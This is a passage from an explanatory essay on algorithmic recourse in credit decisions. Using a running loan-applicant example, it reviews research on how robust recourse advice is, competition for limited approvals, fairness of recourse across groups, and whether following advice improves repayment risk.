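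Much of the extra effort comes from how large $\Delta$ is. A common choice lets every weight in the model move by the maximum amount at once, in the direction that hurts the applicant. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) instead limits the combined size of the changes, and reports that this lowers the price of recourse, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. But a smaller set protects against fewer changes, and neither set covers a lender switching to a model that uses different features.

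### Missing the target

Even if the model stays the same, Ana may not end up exactly where the advice told her to. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, calculate how often such errors lead to a refusal. For a linear model with errors that follow a bell curve, the chance of failure is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $s$ is the margin by which the recommended profile clears the threshold, $\lVert w\rVert$ is the overall size of the model's weights, and $\sigma$ is the typical error in each feature. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$. Advice that stops exactly at the boundary has a margin of zero, so it fails half the time.

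Suppose that only Ana's utilisation is uncertain, and that she typically misses her target by 10 percentage points in either direction. If she aims for 40%, she has a 50% chance of refusal. Aiming for 30% cuts this to 16%, and aiming for 20% cuts it to about 2%, but each step takes one more unit of effort. If she will accept a 5% risk, she should aim for roughly 24%, a margin of about 16 percentage points.

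Pawelczyk and colleagues built this into a method called PROBE, in which the applicant chooses the acceptable risk. They compared it with ROAR and with the method in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021). That method requires an action to work for every profile close to the applicant's, in case the file contains small errors. The table shows how often advice for a logistic regression failed after they added random errors to every feature.

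| Method | Income data: failures | Cost | COMPAS: failures | Cost | Give Me Some Credit: failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 46% | 0.62 | 47% | 0.22 | 45% | 0.49 |
| PROBE | 34% | 1.56 | 28% | 0.63 | 24% | 0.60 |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | 2% | 2.68 | 0% | 1.74 | 35% | 1.27 |
| ROAR | 0% | 3.56 | 0% | 2.99 | 0% | 1.74 |

Eliminating failures took about 4 to 14 times as much effort as the 2017 search. Pawelczyk and colleagues say PROBE's advice takes less effort and is more robust than that of the two worst-case methods, but for these linear models its advantage was mostly the lower effort. They had set it to accept a 35% risk of failure, which few applicants would choose after months of work. PROBE's advantage is clearer with neural networks. On the credit data, ROAR found working advice for only 6% of people, while PROBE found it for everyone.

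Assuming random errors probably overstates the problem for features that people can monitor. If Ana gets down to 41%, she can see that on her statement and pay off a little more before she reapplies. The margin matters more when she can't fine-tune the result, as with a credit score or an exam.

### Retraining on people who followed the advice

Advice alone can also move the model's decision boundary. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Giovan and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 rounds in which 5% of refused people received advice and followed it exactly. After each round, the model was trained further on the updated data, with these people counted as good payers.

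People who follow the easiest advice gather just past the approval boundary. Once the model is retrained on data that labels them as repaying, it also approves slightly weaker applicants. This moves the boundary towards the people still refused, which makes the next round of advice easier to follow, and the process repeats. On one artificial dataset, the final models disagreed with the original about nearly a quarter of people in some cases. On real data about credit-card defaults, the F1 score fell by more than 10 percentage points with some methods.

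This drift helps Ana, because her 5 points would be more than enough. The lender is worse off because it approves more people who are, on average, less likely to repay. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that it may therefore stop offering recourse, which would hurt later applicants.

The result depends on counting everyone who followed the advice as a good payer. If the lender instead waited to see who repaid and retrained its model on those outcomes, the decision boundary would move according to whether the advice had made people more likely to repay.

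Altmeyer and colleagues tried three remedies. One recommended profiles that the model approves with 90% confidence instead of 50%, another penalised advice that would be hard to fit into the current model alongside its other data, and the third pulled people towards the average approved profile. All three reduced the drift on artificial data, but the results on real data were weaker. They work by moving people further past the boundary. This buffer protects Ana if the model becomes stricter and the lender if it becomes looser, but Ana makes the extra effort in both cases.

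### More successful applicants than places

So far, the lender has been able to approve everyone who reaches the threshold. Suppose instead it has money for only 100 loans a month. This month, 90 new applicants score above 6, and 40 people refused earlier, including Ana, come back with exactly 5 points each. They have all done what the lender asked, but only 10 loans are left, so each has a 25% chance. A buffer would help Ana if only she added one, but if all 40 raised their scores to 6, they would still be competing for 10 loans.

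Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition with 100 initial applicants, 10 places per round and 8 to 12 newcomers in each later round. They measured the reliability of recourse as the share who got a place among refused applicants who had since reached the previous threshold. Reliability was close to zero when people followed the advice exactly, at least half of them acted in each round, and at least 9 newcomers joined each round.

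The threshold rarely stayed constant in the simulations, because that requires the number of people who clear the old threshold to match the number of places. When there were fewer newcomers than places, the threshold could fall, so the advice was reliable but people had worked harder than they needed to. The applicants were artificial, with two random features each, so the simulations show how advice can fail but not how often it fails at real lenders.

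Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, computes advice for all refused applicants together. For each of them, the method decides whether to recommend any action, written $\rho$, and what score to aim for, written $q$:

$$\min_{q,\,\rho}\;\; C(q,\rho)-\lambda\,V(q,\rho)$$

$C$ is the average effort per refused person, including effort that doesn't lead to a place. $V$ is the share of refused people who get a place once the threshold has adjusted to everyone's changes, and $\lambda$ sets how much a place is worth compared with effort.

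The lender can set one target for everyone or a personal target for each applicant. If Ana's lender told all 40 people to aim just above 6, and only 12 could reach that target, those 12 would compete for the 10 loans and the other 28 would be spared the effort. With personal targets, the lender can also take each applicant's features into account and advise some people not to try.

Jabbari tested this on four real datasets and two artificial ones. Advising people to reach the old threshold required effort but placed hardly more of them than no advice. Personal targets placed the most people, but a common target was often more efficient at low and moderate success rates. In one test on Californian income data, raising the maximum effort people could make increased the success rate under personal targets from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort from 0.05 to 1.11. At the higher limit, a common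 target placed about as many people with an average effort of 0.61.

Choosing whom to advise also saved effort. In a test on artificial data, advising everyone who could reach their target raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised the success rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. The drawback of choosing is that some refused people get no advice, and some groups miss out more than others. In one test, the method advised about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women.

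If a lender accepts a fixed share $\alpha$ of all applicants, at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ of those it first refused can succeed later, whatever method produced the advice. That is 67% when it accepts 40% of applicants and 25% when it accepts 20%. Each refused applicant who later succeeds also takes a place from someone who would otherwise have had it.

### Sharing places across lenders

Ana could also try another lender, where approval might take less effort. But that lender has limited places too, and other refused applicants may prefer it for the same reason. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) model this as a matching problem in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*. They calculate what each person would have to do to satisfy each lender, and turn the effort $c$ into a benefit $e^{-\gamma c}$, which shrinks as the effort grows, at a rate set by $\gamma$. They then find the assignment with the largest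 total benefit that doesn't exceed any lender's capacity, and compare that total with an ideal in which everyone goes to the lender that is easiest for them.

The experiments used 200 people whom all 15 simulated lenders had refused, with 200 places divided unequally among the lenders. The best assignment achieved 84.1% of the ideal benefit on the credit data and 83.2% on the COMPAS data. Moving places to the lenders that people preferred raised both figures to 100%. That result was guaranteed, because with 200 places for 200 people, a planner can always give each lender exactly as many places as people want. The more informative test penalized moving places, and the benefit still reached 94.8% and 93.1% of the ideal.

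These percentages depend on $\gamma$, which the researchers chose. If $\gamma$ is zero, cost doesn't matter and any assignment that gives everyone a place achieves 100%. A larger value can lower or raise the percentage.

Maximising the total benefit can also leave some people with very demanding advice. Khotanlou and colleagues therefore tried an objective that gives more weight to people who benefit least. On the COMPAS data, this raised the smallest benefit to any matched person from about 0.06 to 0.12 and reduced the total benefit by 3.4%.

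The scheme assumes a central planner who knows every lender's model, assigns applicants and perhaps moves capacity between lenders. Competing banks are unlikely to accept such a planner. The scheme seems more realistic for a public body that runs several services, such as a city allocating places in job-training programmes.

### Promising to honour the advice

Under most of these remedies, the applicant has to do more in case the rules change. It would be simpler for the lender to promise not to change the rules for her. It could tell Ana that it will approve her if she gets her utilisation down to 40% within 12 months and nothing else in her file gets worse, even if its threshold has risen by then.

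Rawal and colleagues, crediting Wachter and colleagues, write that a decision-maker must be able to approve anyone who reapplies after following the advice in full, because otherwise applicants suffer and the decision-maker loses credibility. Upadhyay and colleagues agree, but they propose advice that is more likely to still work after the model changes, rather than a binding promise. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano come closer to such a promise by suggesting a notice that gives applicants a deadline for making the changes.

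Fonseca and colleagues criticise simulations that assume guaranteed approval, including the one by Altmeyer and colleagues, partly because such a guarantee could cost a lender a lot of money. If better data show that people like Ana often default, the lender would still have to make loans it expects to lose money on. None of the experiments described here measured those losses.

For ordinary lending, the promise still seems better than a large buffer. The buffer requires extra effort from Ana whether or not the model changes, whereas the promise loses the lender money only if the model changes, the applicant returns, and the loan then goes bad. The lender also decides when to retrain and can estimate how far its threshold is likely to move, while Ana can do neither. It can limit its losses by keeping the promise period short and excluding applicants who have defaulted since the advice. To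 avoid the drift that Altmeyer and colleagues found, it can wait for repayment records before adding these borrowers to its training data.

The promise doesn't work as well when places are limited. To honour its advice to all 40 returning applicants, Ana's lender would have to turn away 30 newcomers with higher scores. It could promise only as many places as it can reserve, or give everyone an estimate of their chances instead. Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling applicants their percentage chance of success if they make certain changes by a certain date. A lender can estimate this from how many people apply, how many return and how much they typically improve. If Ana had known her chance was 25%, she might have applied somewhere else.

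## Equalising recourse across groups

A lender can keep all its promises to returning applicants and still ask much more of one group than of another. If refused women are on average 4 points short of approval and refused men only 2, women typically have to do more to reverse a refusal, even if the lender approves the same share of women and men.

### Equal approval rates, unequal distances

Most tests of a model's fairness compare groups by the share it approves or by how often it makes mistakes, such as refusing people who would have repaid. Neither kind of test measures how far refused people are from the threshold.

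*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can have equal approval rates and equal error rates across groups and still leave refused people in one group much further from approval than those in another. In its example, with dollar figures added here, a lender approves everyone who earns at least $50,000, and exactly those people would repay. Incomes in both groups follow a bell curve centred on $50,000, but the standard deviation is $10,000 in one group and $20,000 in the other. The lender approves half of each group and never makes a mistake, yet refused people are about $8,000 short on average in the first group and $16,000 short in the second.

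Leaving group membership out of the model doesn't prevent such gaps. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on the German credit data without gender, and the cost of recourse still differed between refused men and women who had the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. Two people can have the same risk score for different reasons, some of which are easier to change than others.

In one matched pair, a man and a woman who had both turned out to be good customers could each have got a loan of $3,684. One option on the man's list was to repay it in 21 months instead of 36 and have a telephone. The nearest equivalent on the woman's list was to repay it in 23 months, have a telephone, find a guarantor and halve the share of her income that went on repayments. But the man had asked for $15,857 and the woman for $7,432, so he would have given up much more of the loan he wanted. Which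 of them had the harder task depends on the formula used to measure difficulty.

### Adding the gap to the training

In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019), Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues proposed training models to narrow such gaps. They measure a person's recourse as the distance from their features to the nearest approved profile, and a group's recourse as the average distance among its refused members, so a higher figure means worse recourse.

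They change the decision boundary to equalise recourse. They also considered leaving the model alone and giving both groups advice that was equally hard to follow, but that would mean recommending unnecessarily hard changes to the group with the easier route, and its members could simply choose easier ones.

Their first version uses a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between approved and refused people. Training minimises

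$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+\nu\sum_i\epsilon_i+\lambda\,\bigl|\,r(G_1^-)-r(G_2^-)\,\bigr|$$

The first two terms come from the ordinary method. The model's weights are $w$, and smaller weights mean a wider margin. The number $\epsilon_i$ measures how far person $i$ is on the wrong side of the margin, and $\nu$ sets how much these errors matter. In the last term, $r(G_1^-)$ and $r(G_2^-)$ are the average distances of the refused people in the two groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap between them matters.

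The gap depends on which applicants the model refuses. The program therefore trains an ordinary model, identifies the applicants it refuses, retrains with the penalty calculated for those applicants, and repeats.

The same method can draw curved boundaries with a kernel, which in effect treats combinations of features as extra features. The distance to the boundary then also counts changes in those extra features, so it no longer corresponds directly to changes a person could make.

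A third version works on models whose formula is unknown. It estimates how far each person is from approval by fitting simple linear models to the model's outputs, then retrains the model with less weight on refused people who are further away. If the nearest refused applicant is 1 point short, she gets full weight, and Ana, who is 4 points short, gets a quarter. Mistakes about distant people matter less in training, so the boundary tends to move towards them. The weights depend on distance alone, so this narrows a gap between groups only if one group has more people far from the boundary.

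The table shows how much the support vector machines reduced the gap, both for the people in the training data and for new people.

| Data | Groups | Straight boundary: training data | Straight boundary: new people | Curved boundary: training data | Curved boundary: new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Men, women | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit-card customers | Married, others | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
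| COMPAS | Men, women | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Under 35, older | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. But a lender uses its model on new applicants, and the gap shrank much less for them than in the training data. The version for unknown models reduced the gap for new people by 14% to 100% and lowered accuracy by up to about 7%. In one case the gap fell by 20% in the training data and by 100% for new people. Most test sets had only 200 people, so chance probably explains much of this variation.

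Using the penalty repeatedly could also make earlier advice wrong. In one simulated run in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024), people at first had to increase one feature to get approved. Fifteen steps later, they had to decrease both, so anyone who had followed the early advice had moved the wrong way. A single run can't show how often this happens.

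### What an average distance hides

Gupta and colleagues' distance ignores what people can change, because they wanted to compare groups and not to advise individuals. They allow some features to be harder to change than others, but treated them all as equally hard in their tests. If Ana's lender did the same, her distance would be 4/√106, or 0.39. The nearest approved profile would barely change her income or her cards. It would mostly change the feature with the largest weight, by giving her minus 0.38 past defaults. Ben's distance would be 1.36, which suggests that he could be approved with a larger change, although he has no recourse within his limits.

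An auditor who does respect those limits can still miss a disparity between groups by comparing average costs. Suppose group one has three refused members whose lowest-cost actions cost 1, 2 and 3. Group two also has three refused members. The lowest-cost actions for two of them cost 2 each, and the third has no recourse. The average can include only people who have an action, so it is 2 for both groups, even though every refused member of group one can eventually get the loan and a third of those in group two can't.

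The average can also rise when a group becomes better off. If the lender approves the person in group one whose cost is 1, the average for those still refused rises from 2 to 2.5. Group one now seems worse off, although one member has a loan and nothing has changed for the other two.

### Comparing a person with herself in another group

Von Kügelgen's team made two changes to Gupta and colleagues' measure. At group level, they still compare average costs, but they calculate each cost with a structural causal model, so it takes side effects into account. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also define fairness for individuals, by asking what recourse would have cost the same person in a different group:

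$$\max_{v,\,a}\;\bigl|\,r(v)-r(v_a)\,\bigr|$$

The cost of recourse for person $v$ is $r(v)$, and $v_a$ is the same person if they had belonged to group $a$, with the same unobserved factors. Recourse is individually fair if $r(v) = r(v_a)$ for every person $v$ and group $a$.

Suppose a man with the same unobserved factors as Ana would earn $10,000 more than she does. Under the equations used earlier, his utilisation would be 70% and his score 4. He could get the loan by paying off a little debt, which takes 1 unit of effort. Ana needs 4 units, and the 3-unit difference is due to her gender.

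Equal group averages don't guarantee individual fairness. In a counterexample from von Kügelgen and colleagues, half of each group has a hidden trait that leads to approval in one group and refusal in the other. The groups have the same approval rate and average recourse cost, but every refused person would have been approved as a member of the other group.

They also prove that fair decisions don't guarantee fair recourse. A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision in another group. The income example meets this condition, because anyone below $50,000 in one group would also be below it in the other. But someone who is $8,000 short in the first group would be $16,000 short in the second. Conversely, groups can have the same average cost of recourse and very different refusal rates.

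The proof relies on the lender giving only a yes or a no. If the lender calculated a probability of repayment, the same person would generally get a different probability in each group, and the model would not be counterfactually fair. So for a lender that uses such probabilities, the two ideas are closer than the proof suggests.

One way to guarantee individual fairness is to use only features that group membership doesn't influence, provided that people in both groups can take the same actions with the same effort. But gender and race influence so many features that few may be left for prediction. Another way is to replace the influenced features with the unobserved factors behind them. Instead of Ana's income, the model would use the part of it that isn't due to her gender. The table shows results on artificial data in which features affect one another.

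| Support vector machine trained on | Accuracy | Gap in average cost | Largest individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features and group membership | 89.5% | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| All features, without group membership | 89.4% | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| All features and group membership, with Gupta and colleagues' penalty | 66.8% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features that group membership doesn't influence | 67.4% | 0.17 | 0 |
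| Those features, plus unobserved factors | 89.6% | 0.70 | 0 |

Gupta and colleagues' penalty reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points here, compared with at most 1% in their own tests, so the loss depends heavily on the data. The last model's only apparent drawback is a large gap in average cost between groups. That gap is odd because group membership affects nothing this model uses, so the averages should match in a large enough sample. The researchers measured them on only 50 refused people per group, so the figures for group gaps may be quite noisy. The model also used the true unobserved factors, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data. A real lender would have to infer them.

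### Advice that sends groups in different directions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also studied census records, using a model that did not use sex, age or nationality. One refused woman, who was at least 38 and not a US national, worked 25 hours a week. The smallest change that would have reversed her prediction was to work 92 hours a week. A male US national in the same age group, with the same unobserved factors, could have reversed his by going to professional school. The study scored the size of the change as 67.0 for her and 5.5 for him.

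The formula exaggerates this difference. It counts one more hour of work a week and one step up the education scale as 1 unit each, which makes a professional degree look more than ten times easier than a very long working week. But the type of advice still differed, with education helping men and longer hours helping people who weren't US nationals.

Two groups can receive equally demanding advice that leads to different jobs or qualifications. If many people followed such advice, the groups would become less alike. Gao and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation*, analysed the delayed effects of recourse and concluded that its large-scale use may increase segregation between social groups. They propose methods of generating advice that reduce this risk, which would remain even if recourse were equally demanding for every group.

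### Counting approved people and people with no way back

Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, give every applicant a burden between 0 and 1:

$$b=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if approved}\\[4pt] \dfrac{e^{c/\lambda}-1}{e^{c/\lambda}+1} & \text{if refused, with recourse at cost } c\\[8pt] 1 & \text{if refused, with no recourse}\end{cases}$$

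The middle line rises from 0 towards 1 as the cost increases, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes it rise faster. With $\lambda=1$, the costs of 1, 2 and 3 in group one become burdens of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, an average of 0.71. Group two has burdens of 0.76, 0.76 and 1, an average of 0.84, so the measure reflects a difference between the groups that the average cost did not. If the lender approves the person whose cost is 1, group one's average falls to 0.56, as it should.

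With $\lambda=0.1$, all six burdens would be almost exactly 1 and the difference would disappear. Boxer and Neill use 0.1, but their costs are mostly between 0.05 and 0.2.

They train models to minimise the sum of four terms:

1. The rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals.
2. The average burden, calculated separately for people who deserve approval and people who don't.
3. The excess burden, which is how much heavier a person's burden is than it would have been in the other group. It is zero for anyone who is better off in their own group.
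4. The difference between the groups' average excess burdens, again calculated separately for deserving and undeserving people.

The separate calculations matter because the average burden can match across groups just because wrongly refused people in one group face the same burden as rightly refused people in the other. The first term also includes a penalty for wrong approvals, since the model could otherwise remove burdens by approving bad risks.

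Every change to the model changes everyone's easiest action, so ordinary training doesn't work. Boxer and Neill instead make small random changes to all the model's weights, measure how the total changes, and adjust the weights accordingly. They repeat this from fresh starting points for 12 hours per model. The table shows results for small neural networks. Error is the average of the two error rates, so a coin toss would score 50%.

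| Data | Training | Error | Coverage | Gap in coverage | Average cost | Gap in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mortgages (gender) | Ordinary | 51.4% | 65.3% | 20.3 points | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| | Equal costs | 51.1% | 77.1% | 11.7 points | 0.089 | 0.013 |
| | Four terms | 51.1% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| German credit (gender) | Ordinary | 40.8% | 97.5% | 1.4 points | 0.083 | 0.018 |
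| | Equal costs | 41.4% | 95.7% | 3.1 points | 0.078 | 0.012 |
| | Four terms | 42.9% | 99.3% | 0.5 points | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Law students (race) | Ordinary | 41.4% | 76.6% | 50.7 points | 0.194 | 0.298 |
| | Equal costs | 41.9% | 68.1% | 93.1 points | 0.149 | 0.343 |
| | Four terms | 45.0% | 100% | 0 points | 0.119 | 0.018 |

Penalising only unequal costs widened the gap in coverage between Black and white law students from 51 to 93 percentage points. It also failed to narrow the gap in cost, although in some runs the researchers couldn't calculate that gap because too few people had recourse.

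The four-term objective did much better on every measure of recourse, but the models were poor predictors. They did no better than chance on the simulated mortgages, and on the law student data the new objective raised the error rate from 41.4% to 45.0%. Giving everyone recourse is easier when models predict this poorly, so the results don't show how the method would affect a lender's accurate model.

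For an audit, one burden score seems less useful than the separate figures behind it. The gap in coverage shows which group has more people who cannot reverse a refusal, the gap in cost shows which group needs more effort to reverse one, and the individual comparison shows how much of the difference group membership causes. The first two need only the model, realistic limits on what applicants can change, and a cost formula, but the third also needs a causal model, which few lenders have. A sensible audit would therefore report coverage and cost for each group, with separate figures for people who would have repaid where that is known, and use the individual comparison only as a rough guide. The burden score is better suited to training, where a program needs a single number to minimise.

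### What narrowing the gap costs a lender

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) estimated the cost of more equal recourse using 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. They matched two public datasets, one with borrowers' gender and the other with repayment records. All the borrowers had received their loans, so a "refused" borrower is one the model would have turned down.

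Women and men defaulted at almost the same rate, 6.9% and 6.8%, and had nearly identical average credit scores. Fang and colleagues trained models to equalise approval rates, error rates or the share of approved people who repay. They found that refused women were further from approval than refused men under each approach. They measured the gap with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the shares of women and men who fall below any given level of effort. Under equal approval rates, the gap averaged 0.125 over five runs but wasn't very stable, with a standard deviation of 0.093.

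Their remedy resembles Gupta and colleagues' penalty, except that it treats immutable features as too difficult to change. Only one of the two versions accounts for side effects. The table shows averages per approved loan over one year for a logistic regression.

| Penalty | Gap closed | Interest | Expected loss | Unexpected loss | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $9,972 | $7,251 | $26,258 | 11.5% |
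| Without side effects, medium | 45% | $9,471 | $7,068 | $25,290 | 10.8% |
| Without side effects, strong | 60% | $9,401 | $7,131 | $25,302 | 10.3% |
| With side effects, weak | 91% | $9,698 | $8,770 | $28,021 | 3.7% |
| With side effects, medium | 99% | $9,820 | $8,885 | $28,377 | 3.6% |

Expected loss is the average amount the lender loses through defaults. Unexpected loss is the extra capital it needs to survive an exceptionally bad year. The return on capital is interest minus expected loss, divided by unexpected loss. This formula leaves out the lender's own borrowing costs, so real returns would be lower.

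Fang and colleagues call the financial cost modest, which is fair for the version without side effects, where the return fell by about a tenth. With side effects, the return fell by two-thirds even under the weakest penalty, and the model became clearly worse at ranking borrowers. When they used a support vector machine instead, both versions closed 60% to 70% of the gap and the financial figures hardly changed, so the cost depends on both the type of model and the penalty.

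Closing the gaps may also help applicants less than it appears to. Fang and colleagues suggest that the version without side effects may have refused some borderline people whom the ordinary model approved. These people need little effort to be approved, so refusing them lowers the average effort required of the refused group without making approval easier for anyone.

Another doubt about the 91% reduction is that it may reflect lower effort for everyone rather than more equal effort. For a logistic regression, effort is the shortfall in a person's score divided by the combined size of the weights on features that people can change. A model can therefore narrow the gap by putting more weight on those features, which helps applicants by reducing everyone's effort but leaves the relative difference between groups as it was. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic doesn't change if everyone's effort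 shrinks in proportion. Under the weakest penalty with side effects, it fell only from 0.126 to 0.108, so the distributions of effort for women and men still differed nearly as much as before.

Fang and colleagues also warn that an effort gap doesn't prove unfair treatment, because refused people in one group may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment. They recommend treating the gap as a reason to look for a model that narrows it without making the lender much worse at judging risk.

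### Changing people's circumstances instead of the model

Sometimes no such model exists. In the example with the $50,000 threshold, the lender already predicts perfectly, and von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that it could equalise recourse completely only by approving everyone or no one. Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that equalising recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged groups, because those who make it assume that the bar was in the right place. In this example the threshold is in the right place, and the inequality in recourse comes from the difference in incomes.

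Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore suggest that society could change the conditions that produce the gap. A constraint on the model makes the lender pay for an inequality it may not have caused, while a subsidy or tax break spreads the cost more widely. They simulated a subsidy for the group with the wider spread of incomes. In dollars, their most effective version would give $15,000 to everyone in that group who is more than $15,000 below the threshold. The recipients would still be refused, so the lender's decisions wouldn't change. The average shortfall in the group would drop from about $16,000 to $9,200, compared with $8,000 in the other group. The subsidy would cost roughly $3,400 per member of the subsidised group.

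The averages would be much closer, but the subsidy would be unfair within the group. Someone who was $16,000 short would end up $1,000 short, while someone who was $14,000 short would get nothing and still be $14,000 short. A payment that shrinks gradually as income rises would avoid this.

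## Whether following the advice makes the applicant a better risk

Like a subsidy, advice that moves applicants closer to the threshold helps the lender only if it also makes them more likely to repay. Suppose Ana follows option A and gets her card balances down to 40% of her limit. She could do it by spending less for eight months, which would leave her with less debt and smaller monthly payments. She could also borrow the money from her brother, and that loan wouldn't appear in any lender's file. Her score rises from 1 to 5 either way, but if she borrows from her brother, she owes as much as before.

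Spending less counts as improvement because it raises her true chance of repaying. Borrowing from her brother changes her features but not that chance, so it is gaming.

### Treating the symptom

Advice can lead people to game a model without anyone intending it. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a Covid test if a model predicts that they aren't infected. In the paper's simulation, the model relies so heavily on symptoms that the hospital admits anyone without them, vaccinated or not. Suppressing symptoms, for instance with cough drops, takes a fifth as much effort as getting vaccinated, so a search for the easiest change recommends cough drops. About 95% of the people who follow this advice are infected, and the hospital admits them all.

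The causal method that Karimi and colleagues proposed gives the same advice, because it leaves out the features' effects on the infection itself.

König and colleagues then retrained the model on equal numbers of records from before and after the advice. Symptoms had become a poor predictor, so the new model turned away everyone who wasn't vaccinated, even if they took cough drops. Retraining had the opposite effect in the simulations by Altmeyer and colleagues, which assumed that nobody gamed the model.

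Many features in lending are partly a cause of default and partly a symptom of other problems that lead to it. Card debt makes a new loan harder to repay because it takes up money each month. But Ana also uses more of her limit than most people on her income, perhaps because of a hospital bill, and people in that position may default because of the bill rather than the cards. The points for utilisation reflect both effects. If she honestly pays down her cards, she gets all 4 points, but her risk may fall by only half as much as 4 points usually indicate.

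### Why better applicants can mean more mistakes

Even if every change were pure improvement, advice could make the lender's decisions less accurate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove this by comparing a model's risk, meaning its expected rate of wrong decisions, without recourse ($R_P$) and with it ($R_Q$):

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(f(X_0),Y)\big],\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

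Here $X_0$ is an applicant's original features, $X$ the features after recourse, and $Y$ whether the applicant repays. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so approving someone who defaults counts the same as refusing someone who would have repaid.

The effect depends on what happens to people's chances when their features change. In what Fokkema and colleagues call the compliant case, someone who moves to a new profile repays as often as people who already had that profile. In the defiant case, they repay only as often as they would have without moving. (The paper avoids calling this gaming, because people may have followed the advice in good faith.)

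The model that makes the fewest mistakes approves anyone who is at least as likely to repay as to default. Someone exactly on its decision boundary therefore has a 50% chance of repaying, and the easiest recourse action takes a refused person exactly there. Suppose that person's chance of repaying was originally $p$, which is less than one half. Refusing them was a mistake with probability $p$. Once they reach the boundary, the lender approves them, and this is a mistake with probability ½ in the compliant case and $1-p$ in the defiant case. Both are larger than $p$. Averaging over all applicants gives the increase in risk:

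$$\text{compliant: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[r\,(\tfrac12-p)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{defiant: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[r\,(1-2p)\big]$$

where $r$ is the probability that a refused person follows the advice, and is zero for people the lender has already approved. The increase in the defiant case is exactly twice as large.

In one example, half the applicants would repay and half wouldn't, and the features of each group follow a bell curve. The best model has an error rate of 0.124 and refuses half the applicants. If every refused person complies, the lender approves everyone and the error rate rises to 0.31. Half of the newly approved people default, which contributes 0.25, and defaults among the people approved from the start contribute the other 0.06. In the defiant case the error rate is 0.5, because the lender approves everyone and half of all applicants default.

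Fokkema and colleagues extend the proof to good but imperfect models. In the defiant case, the error rate rises whenever most of the refused people who act would have defaulted. In the compliant case, that majority has to be larger, by a margin that depends on how far the true chance of default at the decision boundary is from 50%.

They also tested the effect on census records, using models that predict whether someone has a high income. Nobody can observe what a person would have earned with a different profile, so they trained a separate model on 40,000 other records and used its probabilities to generate the outcomes. They assumed that every refused person followed the advice. The table shows the error rate before and after for five of the ten models and all three search methods. One of these methods, Growing Spheres, samples profiles at increasing distances from the person.

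| Model | 2017 search | Growing Spheres | CoGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.33 | 0.21 → 0.35 |
| Boosted trees | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
| Single decision tree | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.46 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.18 → 0.76 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.81 |
| Smallest neural network | 0.16 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.28 |

The error rate rose in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and method. Because the model ends up approving everyone, the error rate after people follow the advice is the share who don't have a high income. For naive Bayes, a simple probability model, it was at least 0.76, which is the share of such people in the original data. The advice got everyone approved without improving their chances of a high income overall, even though the experiment let those chances change with their profiles.

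The fall for the single decision tree is within the margin of error, but the fall for boosted trees is not. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that exceptions may arise when a model is hardly better than guessing about the people it refuses. That explanation doesn't fit the boosted trees, because a model that is wrong about only 15% of people in these data must be right about at least three-quarters of those it refuses. A likelier reason is that a tree model's output jumps at the boundary, so the nearest approved profile can be one where most people have a high income.

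On the home equity data, the error rate rose in all 30 combinations. On the Give Me Some Credit data, where 93% of people repay, it mostly stayed the same or fell. With logistic regression it fell from 0.17 to 0.05, because the model had refused many people who would have repaid. Fokkema and colleagues consider these estimates too noisy to confirm that the error rate fell.

### Error and profit

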